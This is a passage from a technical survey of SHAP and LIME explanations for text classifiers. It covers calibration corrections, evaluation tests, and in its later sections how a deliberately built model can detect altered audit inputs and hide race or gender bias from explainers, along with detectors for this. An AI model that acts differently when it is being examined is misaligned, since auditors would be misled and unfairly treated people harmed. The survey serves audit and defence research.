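Some developers cannot retrain the model they want to explain, for instance because another company runs it. MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its logits, the scores that it converts into class probabilities. If f(x′) is the list of logits for an altered text x′, the corrected logits are

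$$R(f(x'))=W f(x')+b$$

For m classes, W is a table of m × m numbers and b a list of m numbers. A multiple-choice question with four options therefore requires only 20 numbers. MCal chooses them to minimise

$$L(W,b)=E\bigl[-\ln \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W f(x')+b\bigr)_{c(x)}\bigr]$$

where softmax converts logits into probabilities and c(x) is the class that the model predicts for the complete text x. The loss is small when the corrected output for the altered text gives that class a high probability. MCal does not need the true labels, and where the model is wrong about the complete text, the correction aims for the same wrong answer.

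This loss is convex in W and b, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For corrected logits u, the loss on one text is ln Σ exp(u_k) − u_c. The first term is convex in u and the second is linear. Because u is linear in W and b, the loss is also convex in W and b, and averaging over texts preserves this. Fitting is therefore stable, and it took at most five seconds per run in the experiments that Sridhar and colleagues timed. Convexity does not guarantee that a linear correction is adequate or that it works on new texts.

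Because the bias depends on how much of the text is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each removal rate. The explainer then applies the map whose rate is closest to that of the altered text.

#### The experiment on medical questions

The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, with between 0% and 90% of the words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". The alternatives to MCal included deleting the missing words, blocking attention to them, and fine-tuning the model on questions with half the tokens missing on average.

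Fine-tuning still left a missingness bias of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA, not far below the 0.19 in the earlier example with 80% positive labels. Retraining worked much better on the three tabular datasets, where the bias was below 0.007. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often did better than retraining and the other alternatives across text, images and tables, without reducing accuracy on MedQA.

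MCal had one advantage in the comparison with retraining: it used a separate map for each removal rate, whereas a single retrained model had to handle all of them. If each token of a 100-token question is removed with a probability of one half, between 35 and 65 tokens almost always remain, so the retrained model was trained on few questions missing 90% of their words. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal usually did worse than retraining when it also had to use a single map for all rates.

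#### What the correction does to attributions

Attributions can still be wrong after missingness bias is reduced. At the minimum of the loss, the average corrected probability of each class equals the share of complete texts that the model assigns to that class, at least on the texts used for fitting. But a map with W = 0 can also match these averages by returning the overall class shares for every altered text. SHAP would then give every word in a review the same attribution. MCal would normally find a better map, but the matching averages alone could not show that it had.

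Some corrections also leave the ranking of the words unchanged. If a two-class classifier leans towards "positive" and the map only subtracts a constant from its log-odds at each removal rate, every word's attribution changes by the same amount. This is the uniform shift described earlier. On the log-odds scale, the ranking can change only if the map also rescales or mixes the logits.

The evidence that MCal improves explanations comes mainly from brain scans. When Sridhar and colleagues kept only the regions of each scan that LIME or SHAP had ranked highest, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell less with MCal than without it. However, MCal is fitted to restore the original prediction on altered inputs, so confidence would probably fall less even if the ranking of the regions had not improved. In similar tests on text, counterfactual training often made confidence fall more,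 because the classifier learned to be less certain when evidence was missing.

For text, Sridhar and colleagues show LIME explanations of GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions. In one question about a drug's side effects, the correction raised the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only describes a location. The new scores look medically sensible, but this doesn't establish that the model relies on those words. They say medical experts would still need to check such results.

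The method also becomes impractical when there are many classes. If a language model chooses the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000, W has 2.5 billion entries. Using only the diagonal of W reduces this to 50,000, but then the map cannot mix the scores of different tokens.

### Calibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the reviews it gives a 0.70 probability of being positive, 70% should be positive. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that explanations require the model to be calibrated on altered inputs as well as complete ones.

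Their main result concerns the importance of features across a whole dataset. They define the predictive power of a set S as the amount by which the model's average loss falls when it sees the features in S instead of none, and prove that

$$\text{power}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset)+I(f_S;Y)-\mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the model's output with no features is from the true class shares. The second is the information the model's output for S carries about the label Y, and the third is the calibration error of that output. Only the second term describes what the features contribute.

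Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but a classifier returns 0.80 for a text made up only of mask tokens. The first term is then 0.22. If revealing the word "the" changes the output to 0.50 for every review, "the" has a predictive power of 0.22, although it contains no information about sentiment. A calibrated classifier would have returned 0.50 for the masked text, and "the" would have had a predictive power of zero.

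Decker and colleagues prove a limit on how far calibration errors can distort attributions for individual predictions, but it is too loose to be useful here. At 95% confidence, the limit on the average squared difference is at least 4.9, while the squared difference can never exceed 4 because the Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1. Decker and colleagues also note that nobody can check calibration on a single input, because it is a property of many predictions taken together.

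Their remedy, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a number called the temperature, with a different temperature for each range of removal rates. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Unlike MCal, ReCalX needs true labels to find the right values. Decker and colleagues tested it on tables and images but not on text:

- On images, it reduced the largest calibration error by at least 80%. The usual practice of fitting one temperature on complete images sometimes made matters worse. For one vision transformer, it raised the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306.
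- On a table of electricity data, they removed the three features with the highest Shapley values and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when the ranking came from ReCalX and by 24% when it came from the original model.

The second result is stronger evidence than a lower calibration error because it tests whether the highest-ranked features matter for the task. However, the loss depends on a newly trained model, so the result reflects the data as much as the original model.

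Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which class comes first. ReCalX therefore cannot correct a lean in the predicted labels, which is what MCal is designed to do. It can still change the sign of an attribution. In the "not bad" example with deletion, the log-odds of "positive" are 1.39 for the full text, −0.85 for "not", −2.94 for "bad" and 0 for the empty text. A temperature of 2 for the one-word texts halves their log-odds:

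| Temperature for one-word texts | Attribution of "not" | Attribution of "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.74 | −0.36 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.17 | 1.39 |

Every text keeps its predicted label, but "bad" now counts towards a positive prediction. Decker and colleagues prove that their correction preserves the information the outputs carry about the label, but this does not mean that it preserves the explanation.

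### Which model the explanation describes

A classifier trained on altered texts is a different function from the original. This is not a problem if the developer deploys the retrained classifier, because the decisions and the explanations then come from the same model. The drawback is the small loss of accuracy that Hase and colleagues measured.

Retraining a copy of the model only to explain the original is a problem if the original stays in use. Hase and colleagues make this objection to EVAL-X, an earlier method that evaluates explanations with a separate model trained on incomplete inputs. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on "Posting". A copy trained on posts with random words missing would often have to do without that word, and so might learn to use words about religion. The copy's explanations would look reasonable while the original continued to rely on "Posting". Comparing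 the two classifiers on complete posts might not reveal the difference, because they could give the same labels for different reasons.

MCal and ReCalX don't change the original model's internal workings, so they carry less of this risk. If the explainer corrects only the outputs for altered texts, the correction is in effect part of the value function. The attributions then add up to the original model's output for the review minus the corrected v(no words). They also depend on the texts used to fit the correction, so two users with different samples could get different scores for the same review and classifier. Sridhar and colleagues avoid the mismatch between corrected and original outputs by assuming that the corrected classifier is the one deployed.

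A correction can also hide behaviour that a user needs to know about. If a company's classifier receives cut-off messages and labels most of them "complaint", MCal may remove this bias from the explanation while the uncorrected classifier continues to mislabel the messages.

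## Testing which removal rule explains a model better

Removal rules, generated replacements and corrected outputs all change the attributions, and for a real classifier there are no known correct attributions to compare them with. Researchers therefore usually test an explanation by removing the words it ranks highest. If the ranking is correct, this should change the output more than removing other words. The test also needs a removal rule, and the choice of rule can determine which explanation scores best.

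### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A deletion curve shows the probability of the predicted class as the tester removes words one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest. A good explanation makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it is small.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two related measures. If f is the probability of the predicted class and r is the set of highest-scoring words in text x, then

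$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

The model receives the text without the words in r for comprehensiveness and only those words for sufficiency. High comprehensiveness means the model needed the words, and low sufficiency means they are almost enough on their own. Both scores depend on how many words r contains, so DeYoung and colleagues average each score over versions of r that contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

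In the "not bad" example with deletion, an explanation that ranks "not" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The two values are swapped for an explanation that ranks "bad" first, so both measures favour "not". If "not" is removed first, the deletion curve runs from 0.80 to 0.05 to 0.50, and the area under it is 0.35. If "bad" is removed first, the curve runs from 0.80 to 0.30 to 0.50, and the area is 0.475. Both curves rise at the end because this classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.50, regardless of how good the explanation is.

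LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven ERASER datasets. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the decisive words, it reached 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention weights and 0.081 for random scores. However, LIME was the only one of these methods that computes its scores by removing words, and comprehensiveness is also measured by removing words.

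### Why a test favours its own removal rule

The problem is clearest with two of the reference texts used earlier for "not bad". All the credit goes to "bad" when the reference is "not good", and to "not" when it is "very bad". The table shows how far the output falls when a tester removes the top-ranked word under three rules.

| Explanation | Top word | Test with "not good" | Test with "very bad" | Test with deletion |
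|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference "not good" | "bad" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reference "very bad" | "not" | 0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Each explanation scores higher on the test that uses its own reference, and the other one scores zero. Deletion favours "not", but it is a third removal rule, and there is no more reason to consider it neutral than the other two.

The same circularity affects leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing one word from the complete text lowers the output. If a deletion curve uses the same removal rule, no other explanation can produce a larger fall at its first step. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which scores features by the effect of setting them to zero. In theory, no method should score better than it on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. Huang and Chan's tests count changes in the predicted class instead,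 which may weaken this advantage.

### The dispute over input marginalization

Input marginalization scored best on Kim and colleagues' deletion test, which used BERT to replace the removed tokens, as input marginalization itself does. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced this result, then added an ordinary deletion curve and a simple method for comparison, leave-one-out scores based on deletion. They measured the area under each curve up to the removal of 20% of the tokens, where a smaller area is better.

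| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test uses BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Input marginalization scores best on both datasets when the test replaces words using BERT, and worst on both when the test deletes them. Pham and colleagues conclude that the original test was biased towards input marginalization, and that the ordinary deletion curve is biased towards explanations that delete words. They expect similar bias in insertion curves, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

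They then compared input marginalization with leave-one-out deletion on four other measures, using BERT classifiers and up to three datasets:

- **Retraining.** They removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens from the SST-2 texts and trained new classifiers on what was left. In one version they deleted these tokens, and in another they let BERT replace them. A lower accuracy means that the explanation found more useful words. The only statistically significant difference was at 10% with deletion, where accuracy was 74.6% for the leave-one-out ranking and 76.2% for input marginalization. It was 89.2% after random deletions.
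- **Human highlights.** Leave-one-out scores agreed better with the words that annotators had marked. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.53 against 0.52 on film reviews and 0.23 against 0.09 on MultiRC, where the texts are much longer.
- **Random weights.** An explanation should change if the classifier does. After Pham and colleagues randomised the last layer of the SST-2 classifiers, 71% of the leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization.

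Agreement with annotators is weak evidence of what a classifier uses, and the retraining results are mostly ties. The evidence therefore supports Pham and colleagues' modest claim that they found no sign that input marginalization is better than deletion.

One reason is that words BERT can easily guess get scores near zero, a weakness noted earlier. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gives each of these three words a probability above 0.96 when only that word is missing. Their scores stayed near zero even after three randomisations of the classifier. Across the three datasets, BERT's first guess for a missing word was correct 49% to 65% of the time, and the correct guesses had an average probability of more than 0.8.

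Newer methods for generative models can have the same weakness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the response given the full prompt, and the denominator is its average probability over all tokens that could stand in that position. If the model gives the original token probability q, the denominator is at least q times the numerator, so the score cannot exceed ln(1/q). For q = 0.98, the limit is about 0.02, however much the response depends on the token.

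The other reason is that deleting a single word did little damage for BERT's suggestions to repair. Deletion lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, and replacing the word with BERT's suggestion lowered it by 0.2 to 4.9. Removing about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points, so Pham and colleagues also tested a version of LIME that fills every gap with BERT's most likely word. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers retrained on SST-2 without the highest-scoring tokens, so lower is again better.

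| Tokens removed | LIME, test deletes | LIME with BERT, test deletes | LIME, test uses BERT | LIME with BERT, test uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

BERT's replacements improved LIME even when the test deleted words, so the improvement cannot be due entirely to the explanation and the test using the same removal rule. Agreement with human highlights was slightly lower, at 0.56 instead of 0.57. The LIME result is more relevant to SHAP than the leave-one-out result because KernelSHAP, like LIME, hides half the words on average. However, Pham and colleagues did not test SHAP.

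### Comparing different models

Some researchers have used the same tests to decide which of two classifiers is easier to explain. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, argue against this practice. They measure fidelity by replacing words with unknown-word tokens in order of importance until the predicted class changes. If the class changes after 30% of a text's tokens are replaced, the text has a fidelity of 70%. The classifier's score is the average over all texts.

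BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic Wikipedia comments had nearly the same F1 scores (90.3 and 90.7), but their fidelity was 30.4% and 11.8%. RoBERTa never changed its prediction on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. On tweets about climate change, RoBERTa had the higher fidelity, so the gap does not show that one type of model is generally easier to explain.

Crothers and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the models respond differently to texts unlike their training data. Masking just two tokens of a short film review moved BERT's and RoBERTa's internal vectors far from those of ordinary reviews. For a review fragment that begins "The beautiful images", the probability of "positive" fell from 99% to 72% after three masks and then rose to 95% after two more, although the top-ranked words were sensible. Second, it may be wrong to expect the predicted class to change.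 About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic, so a classifier that keeps its prediction may be robust.

They still consider these measures meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that such comparisons also depend on the test's removal rule, which can reverse the ranking even when the model stays the same.

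A developer can also raise the scores deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure that increased the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of clinical trials. The classifier's F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.2.

### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the retraining test for image classifiers, calling it RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with an average colour in both the training and the test images, then trained a new network from scratch. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to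 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.5% with it.

ROAR takes a lot of computation because the tester has to explain every training example and train several models, five in Hooker and colleagues' tests, for each explanation method and removal rate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that was explained. For example, if a text classifier uses "Burkina" and ignores "Faso", deleting "Burkina" from all texts lets the new model learn the same label from "Faso". Accuracy then stays the same, even though the explanation correctly identified the word the original classifier used.

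The removal itself can also give the new model information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained image classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Something similar may have happened with LIME on text, where accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5% when Pham and colleagues deleted 30% of the tokens instead of 20%. LIME's highest-ranked words depend on the predicted class, so the choice of deleted words can reveal the label.

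### Planted rules

A tester can also train a classifier on data with a known rule and check whether an explanation finds the words in that rule. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with two film-review datasets, SST-2 and the longer IMDB reviews, and with toxic comments from Wikipedia. They added artificial examples in which special tokens determined the label, using three types of rule:

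1. A single token determines the label.
2. A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
3. The order of two tokens determines the label.

The resulting BERT classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that contained the special tokens. Classifiers trained on the original data were right only 50% of the time on the same texts, so the high accuracy had to come from the planted rules.

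Bastings and colleagues then ran LIME with three removal rules. Precision is the share of planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. The table averages their BERT results over the three types of rule, with 3,000 altered texts per explanation.

| Dataset | Unknown-word tokens | Mask tokens | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| IMDB | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

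Unknown-word tokens did best on two datasets and deletion on the third. Bastings and colleagues suspect that mask tokens did worse because fine-tuning never uses them but does train the unknown-word token. With LSTM classifiers, an older type of network, unknown-word tokens and deletion both had an average precision of 0.85.

For BERT, the method mattered more than the removal rule. Gradient scores measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector, without removing any words. Their precision was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. But they have no sign, so they cannot show whether a word supports the prediction, and they did much worse on the LSTM classifiers.

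Planted rules avoid the circularity because the correct answer comes from how the tester built the data, but the result applies to a specially trained classifier and an artificial rule. Precision measures only which words rank highest, not whether an attribution should be 0.2 or 0.4. Bastings and colleagues tested LIME rather than SHAP and trained each classifier only once.

Recent tests with known answers address related questions. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tests how well LIME, a gradient method and a method based on attention heads detect shortcuts in text classifiers, so it varies the explanation method more than the removal rule. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model rather than to words, using 100 pairs of inputs that differ by a known edit. SHAP scored 0.79 at finding the features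 affected by insertions but only 0.52 for removals, where 0.5 is chance.

### Agreement between removal rules

The easiest test is to compute the attributions under several removal rules and check which conclusions hold under all of them. It needs no retraining and can be run on the model and text being explained. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) offers two suitable versions of one method for prompts. One omits the absent concepts, and the other uses GPT-4o mini to replace them with neutral words that fit the grammar.

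Disagreement between removal rules shows that a score depends on the rule, but scores that agree can still be wrong, because different rules can fail in the same way. When Bastings and colleagues planted a rule with two required tokens in the long IMDB reviews, LIME's precision was between 0.76 and 0.78 under all three removal rules. On average, a reader would have had to go about 100 tokens down the ranking to find both tokens.

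### Checks for users

A user who has a SHAP explanation of a single text can check it as follows:

1. Report the removal rule, the output scale and v(no words) along with the attributions. A value of v(no words) far from the average output on real texts is a warning that the removal rule may favour one class.
2. Repeat the explanation under the same rule with a different random seed, unless the first run covered every coalition. This shows how much the scores vary through sampling alone.
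3. Repeat it under a second rule that changes the text in a different way. Deletion and mask tokens are a better pair than mask tokens and unknown-word tokens, which both leave a marker in each gap. The estimator, the scored units and the coalitions should stay the same.
4. Treat a word as undetermined if its sign or rank changes between the rules. Two words with almost equal scores may swap places without consequence, and it is enough to report them as tied.
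5. Remove each undetermined word from the otherwise complete text and report the change in output under both rules.

In the "not bad" example, "not" has a positive attribution and ranks first with both deletion and mask tokens, but "bad" is undetermined because its attribution changes sign. The classifier still uses "bad", since removing only that word from the full review lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.50 with deletion and by 0.40 with a mask token. Its effect in the full review is therefore positive under both rules, even though its Shapley value is not.

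## How a biased model can be hidden from SHAP and LIME

Suppose a regulator suspects that a model for screening job applications discriminates against women, and uses SHAP or LIME to measure how much the word "she" contributes to the model's scores. Both methods rely almost entirely on the model's scores for applications with missing words, which no applicant would send. A dishonest company could therefore deploy a model that discriminates on complete applications but ignores gender on incomplete ones. The regulator would then get an explanation in which gender hardly matters, even though the model treats real applicants unfairly.

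*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares hiding a model's bias from explanation methods to the diesel scandal, in which car software reduced exhaust emissions only during official tests. More samples would not help a regulator detect the bias, because even exact Shapley values are computed from the model's outputs on the altered texts.

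### What remains visible in the Shapley values

Suppose the model gives a ten-word application a score of 0.20 because it contains "she", and would give it 0.70 without the bias. Whenever a word is missing, the model behaves as if it had no bias. These numbers are invented. Only the complete text then has an output that reflects the bias, and this text has a weight of 1/M in the Shapley value of each of the M words. The attribution of word i is therefore

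$$\phi_i=\phi_i^{\text{fair}}+\frac{b-h}{M}$$

where φᵢ^fair is the attribution that the word would have under the unbiased behaviour, b is the biased score of 0.20 and h is the unbiased score of 0.70. The last term is −0.50/10 = −0.05 for every word. "She" has no effect on the unbiased behaviour, so its attribution is −0.05, the same as for any other word that the unbiased behaviour ignores. If the model also subtracted 0.50 from the score of every incomplete text with "she" in it, the attribution of "she" would be −0.50.

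SHAP's attributions must still add up, so it spreads the missing 0.50 evenly over the ten words, where a reader is unlikely to connect it with gender. LIME's attributions don't have to add up, and the complete text is only one of the thousands of texts in its linear fit, so even this small trace would almost disappear.

### Experiments on court, crime and credit data

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated the weakness on three tabular datasets. COMPAS contains the criminal histories and risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States, and German Credit describes loan applicants. For each dataset, they wrote a classifier that based its decisions on a single sensitive feature: race for COMPAS, the white share of the population for Communities and Crime, and gender for German Credit.

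Slack and colleagues then combined each classifier with a harmless one that made the prediction when an input looked altered. The harmless classifier based its predictions on one or two "decoy" features. In COMPAS and Communities and Crime, these were random columns they had added to the data. In German Credit, the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanations of test cases.

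| Dataset | Records | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 91% | 85% | – |

In one LIME explanation from COMPAS, race had a coefficient of −0.42 before the change and 0.0 afterwards, while the decoy's coefficient rose from 0.0 to 0.42. With two decoys, LIME ranked them as the top two features for nearly all cases. The German Credit figures are the least precise because the test set, 10% of the data, contained only 100 people.

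The introduction to *Fooling LIME and SHAP* states that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case. The results are less absolute, especially for SHAP, where race still ranked first for 16% of the COMPAS defendants with one decoy and 33% with two. An auditor who explained the decisions on 20 random defendants would expect to find race ranked first about three times with one decoy and six or seven times with two. Reviewing many explanations therefore gives much more protection than reviewing one.

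### Why two decoys worked less well against SHAP

Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker result with two decoys to SHAP's sum property, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one is the most informative. The formula above shows how this can happen.

Suppose a table has seven ordinary features, including race, and the harmless classifier depends on random decoys that are equally often 0 and 1. With two decoys, it returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, as in the experiments. The biased classifier returns 1 for a certain defendant, and the harmless one would return 0. If the model distinguished altered inputs from real ones perfectly, the Shapley values would be:

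| Feature | One decoy | Two decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Each decoy | −0.375 | −0.139 |
| Race | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Each of the other six features | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single decoy accounts for the harmless classifier's whole departure from its average, −0.50, while two decoys share it. The remaining difference of 1 between the two classifiers is spread evenly over all the features. Ignoring signs, a decoy's attribution therefore exceeds that of race by 0.25 when there is one decoy, but by less than 0.03 when there are two. In practice, the model misclassifies some altered inputs as real, and race determines its output on those. With two decoys, a few such errors can be enough to make race the top-ranked feature.

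### The limits of the deception

Mistakes in the other direction also work against the company, because a real person whose data look altered gets the harmless decision. The models designed to mislead LIME agreed with the original biased classifier on every test case. Those designed to mislead SHAP agreed with it on 91% of test cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. Since a random decoy agrees with the biased decision about half the time by chance, the 9% disagreement on COMPAS suggests that roughly 18% of the defendants got the harmless decision.

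The level of agreement may depend on details of the set-up. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the SHAP experiments with a background of 20 cluster centres instead of 10. They found similar agreement on COMPAS (91% to 93%) and German Credit (83%) but much higher agreement on Communities and Crime (97% to 99%).

The deception can work even when the model recognises altered inputs imperfectly. On COMPAS, LIME was resistant when the F1 score for recognising them was low, but became very vulnerable once it exceeded 0.8. SHAP was affected from about 0.45, but the effect grew more gradually, and only very accurate recognition hid race completely.

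A company also has to anticipate which explainer will be used. Models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, and those designed for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. This is probably partly because LIME's version for tables adds random noise to every value, whereas SHAP replaces some values and keeps the others. Changing the settings of either method gave little protection. Different widths and distance measures for LIME made no difference, and neither did giving SHAP a background of 5 or 15 cluster centres instead of the 10 that Slack and colleagues had assumed. A background of zeros strengthened the deception of SHAP.

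Whoever picks the background sample can also shift SHAP scores without changing the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) selectively chose real records for the sample, which typically reduced the sensitive feature's score by 50% to 90%, depending on the dataset. For text, the person would choose the reference text instead, and that choice could move all the credit from one word to the other in the "not bad" example.

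### What carries over to text

Text models probably have the same weakness. An altered row in a table has a plausible value in every column, and only the combination may look odd. A mask token is much more conspicuous because users do not normally type one. It is also the same filler in every gap, like the background of zeros. Deletion leaves no marker, but SHAP often deletes half the words or more, and the remaining text rarely reads like something a person would submit.

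SHAP and LIME are also more alike on text than on tables. LIME's text version removes words, as SHAP does, so a model that behaves differently on incomplete texts could mislead both. The poor transfer from LIME to SHAP on tables may therefore not hold for text. The LIME percentages for tables also do not predict how often the method would fail on text, because LIME alters tables in a different way.

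The deception would be harder in text when real and altered inputs look alike. Real users send cut-off messages, lists of keywords and sentences with missing words. A model that treated all of these as altered would give the users who sent them the fair decision, so it would agree less often with the original biased model. Some altered texts also look normal, because deleting a single word can leave an ordinary phrase, and so can replacing several words with words from a well-chosen reference text. The risk therefore depends on the removal rule and on how many words are missing.

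All of this is inference from results on tabular data. Slack and colleagues did not test text classifiers, and the studies of defences by Carmichael and Scheirer and by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also use tables. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which concerns text, cites Slack and colleagues to support its claim that "broken" inputs make explanations misleading. The argument is plausible, but experiments on tables do not show how often a biased text model would escape detection.

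### Gender bias hidden from gradient-based explanations

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed directly, in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, that a text model's bias can be hidden from gradient-based explanations, which are a different kind from SHAP and LIME. They trained a BERT classifier to decide whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician, and encouraged gender bias by leaving out nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians. They then merged the classifier with a small second model that had large gradients on common words such as "the" but almost no influence on the predictions. Gradient-based explanations of the merged model therefore pointed to those common words.

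The table compares the average score of gender pronouns with the average score of all tokens.

| Explanation method | Original classifier | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 15% above average | 56% below average |
| SmoothGrad | 17% above average | 51% below average |
| Integrated Gradients | 43% above average | 54% above average |

Accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%, so the change to the model was not visible in its performance. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the text, was affected almost as much as the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the text. It gives the same scores to any two models whose outputs agree on all inputs, which explains why a change that left the outputs almost intact had little effect on it. However, in a variant for film reviews, where Wang and colleagues also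 trained the original classifier to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked common words first in 46.7% of the reviews, compared with 10.0% for the original.

Wang and colleagues expect SHAP and LIME to be unaffected because neither uses gradients. The Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs for the altered texts, so a model can hide its bias from SHAP only by changing those outputs. The biography experiment therefore shows that a biased text classifier can look harmless to an auditor, but not that SHAP would miss the bias.

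It is also unclear whether one model could mislead all these methods at once. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. A gradient measures how the model behaves close to the complete text, so it might reveal a bias that disappears only when words are missing. Slack and colleagues left open whether their kind of deception works on gradient methods.

### Looking for inconsistent answers

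Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect a model that switches between two behaviours by comparing its answers on similar inputs. The auditor first collects real inputs and records the model's decisions on them. For each altered input, the auditor then finds the 15 most similar real inputs and computes

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here d_same is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same decision as the altered input, and d_other is the distance to the farthest with the opposite decision. If d_same is 2 and d_other is 6, the score is 0.75. If the altered input had received the opposite decision, the two distances would swap and the score would be 0.25. If no neighbour shares the altered input's decision, the score is zero.

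The auditor also scores real inputs that were not among the reference cases. If the altered inputs have much lower scores than the real ones, the model probably applies a different rule to them. The table shows the gap between the two groups, roughly the difference between their average scores.

| Explainer and dataset | Honest use of the biased classifier | Model that hides its bias |
|---|---|---|
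| LIME, COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| SHAP, German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

Carmichael and Scheirer caught every deceptive model without a false alarm when the alarm threshold was between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The SHAP range is wide, but the LIME range is so narrow that random variation between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, could cause an error. They identified these ranges from the same datasets on which they report success, so an auditor with new data would not know in advance where to set the threshold.

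A second procedure is meant to repair the explanation by discarding altered inputs with suspiciously low scores and drawing new ones until there are enough. The repaired explanations were close to those produced for the biased classifier when it wasn't disguised, and race became prominent again on COMPAS. The repair was incomplete for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where race appeared more often as the second most important feature but not as the first, though the detector still flagged that model.

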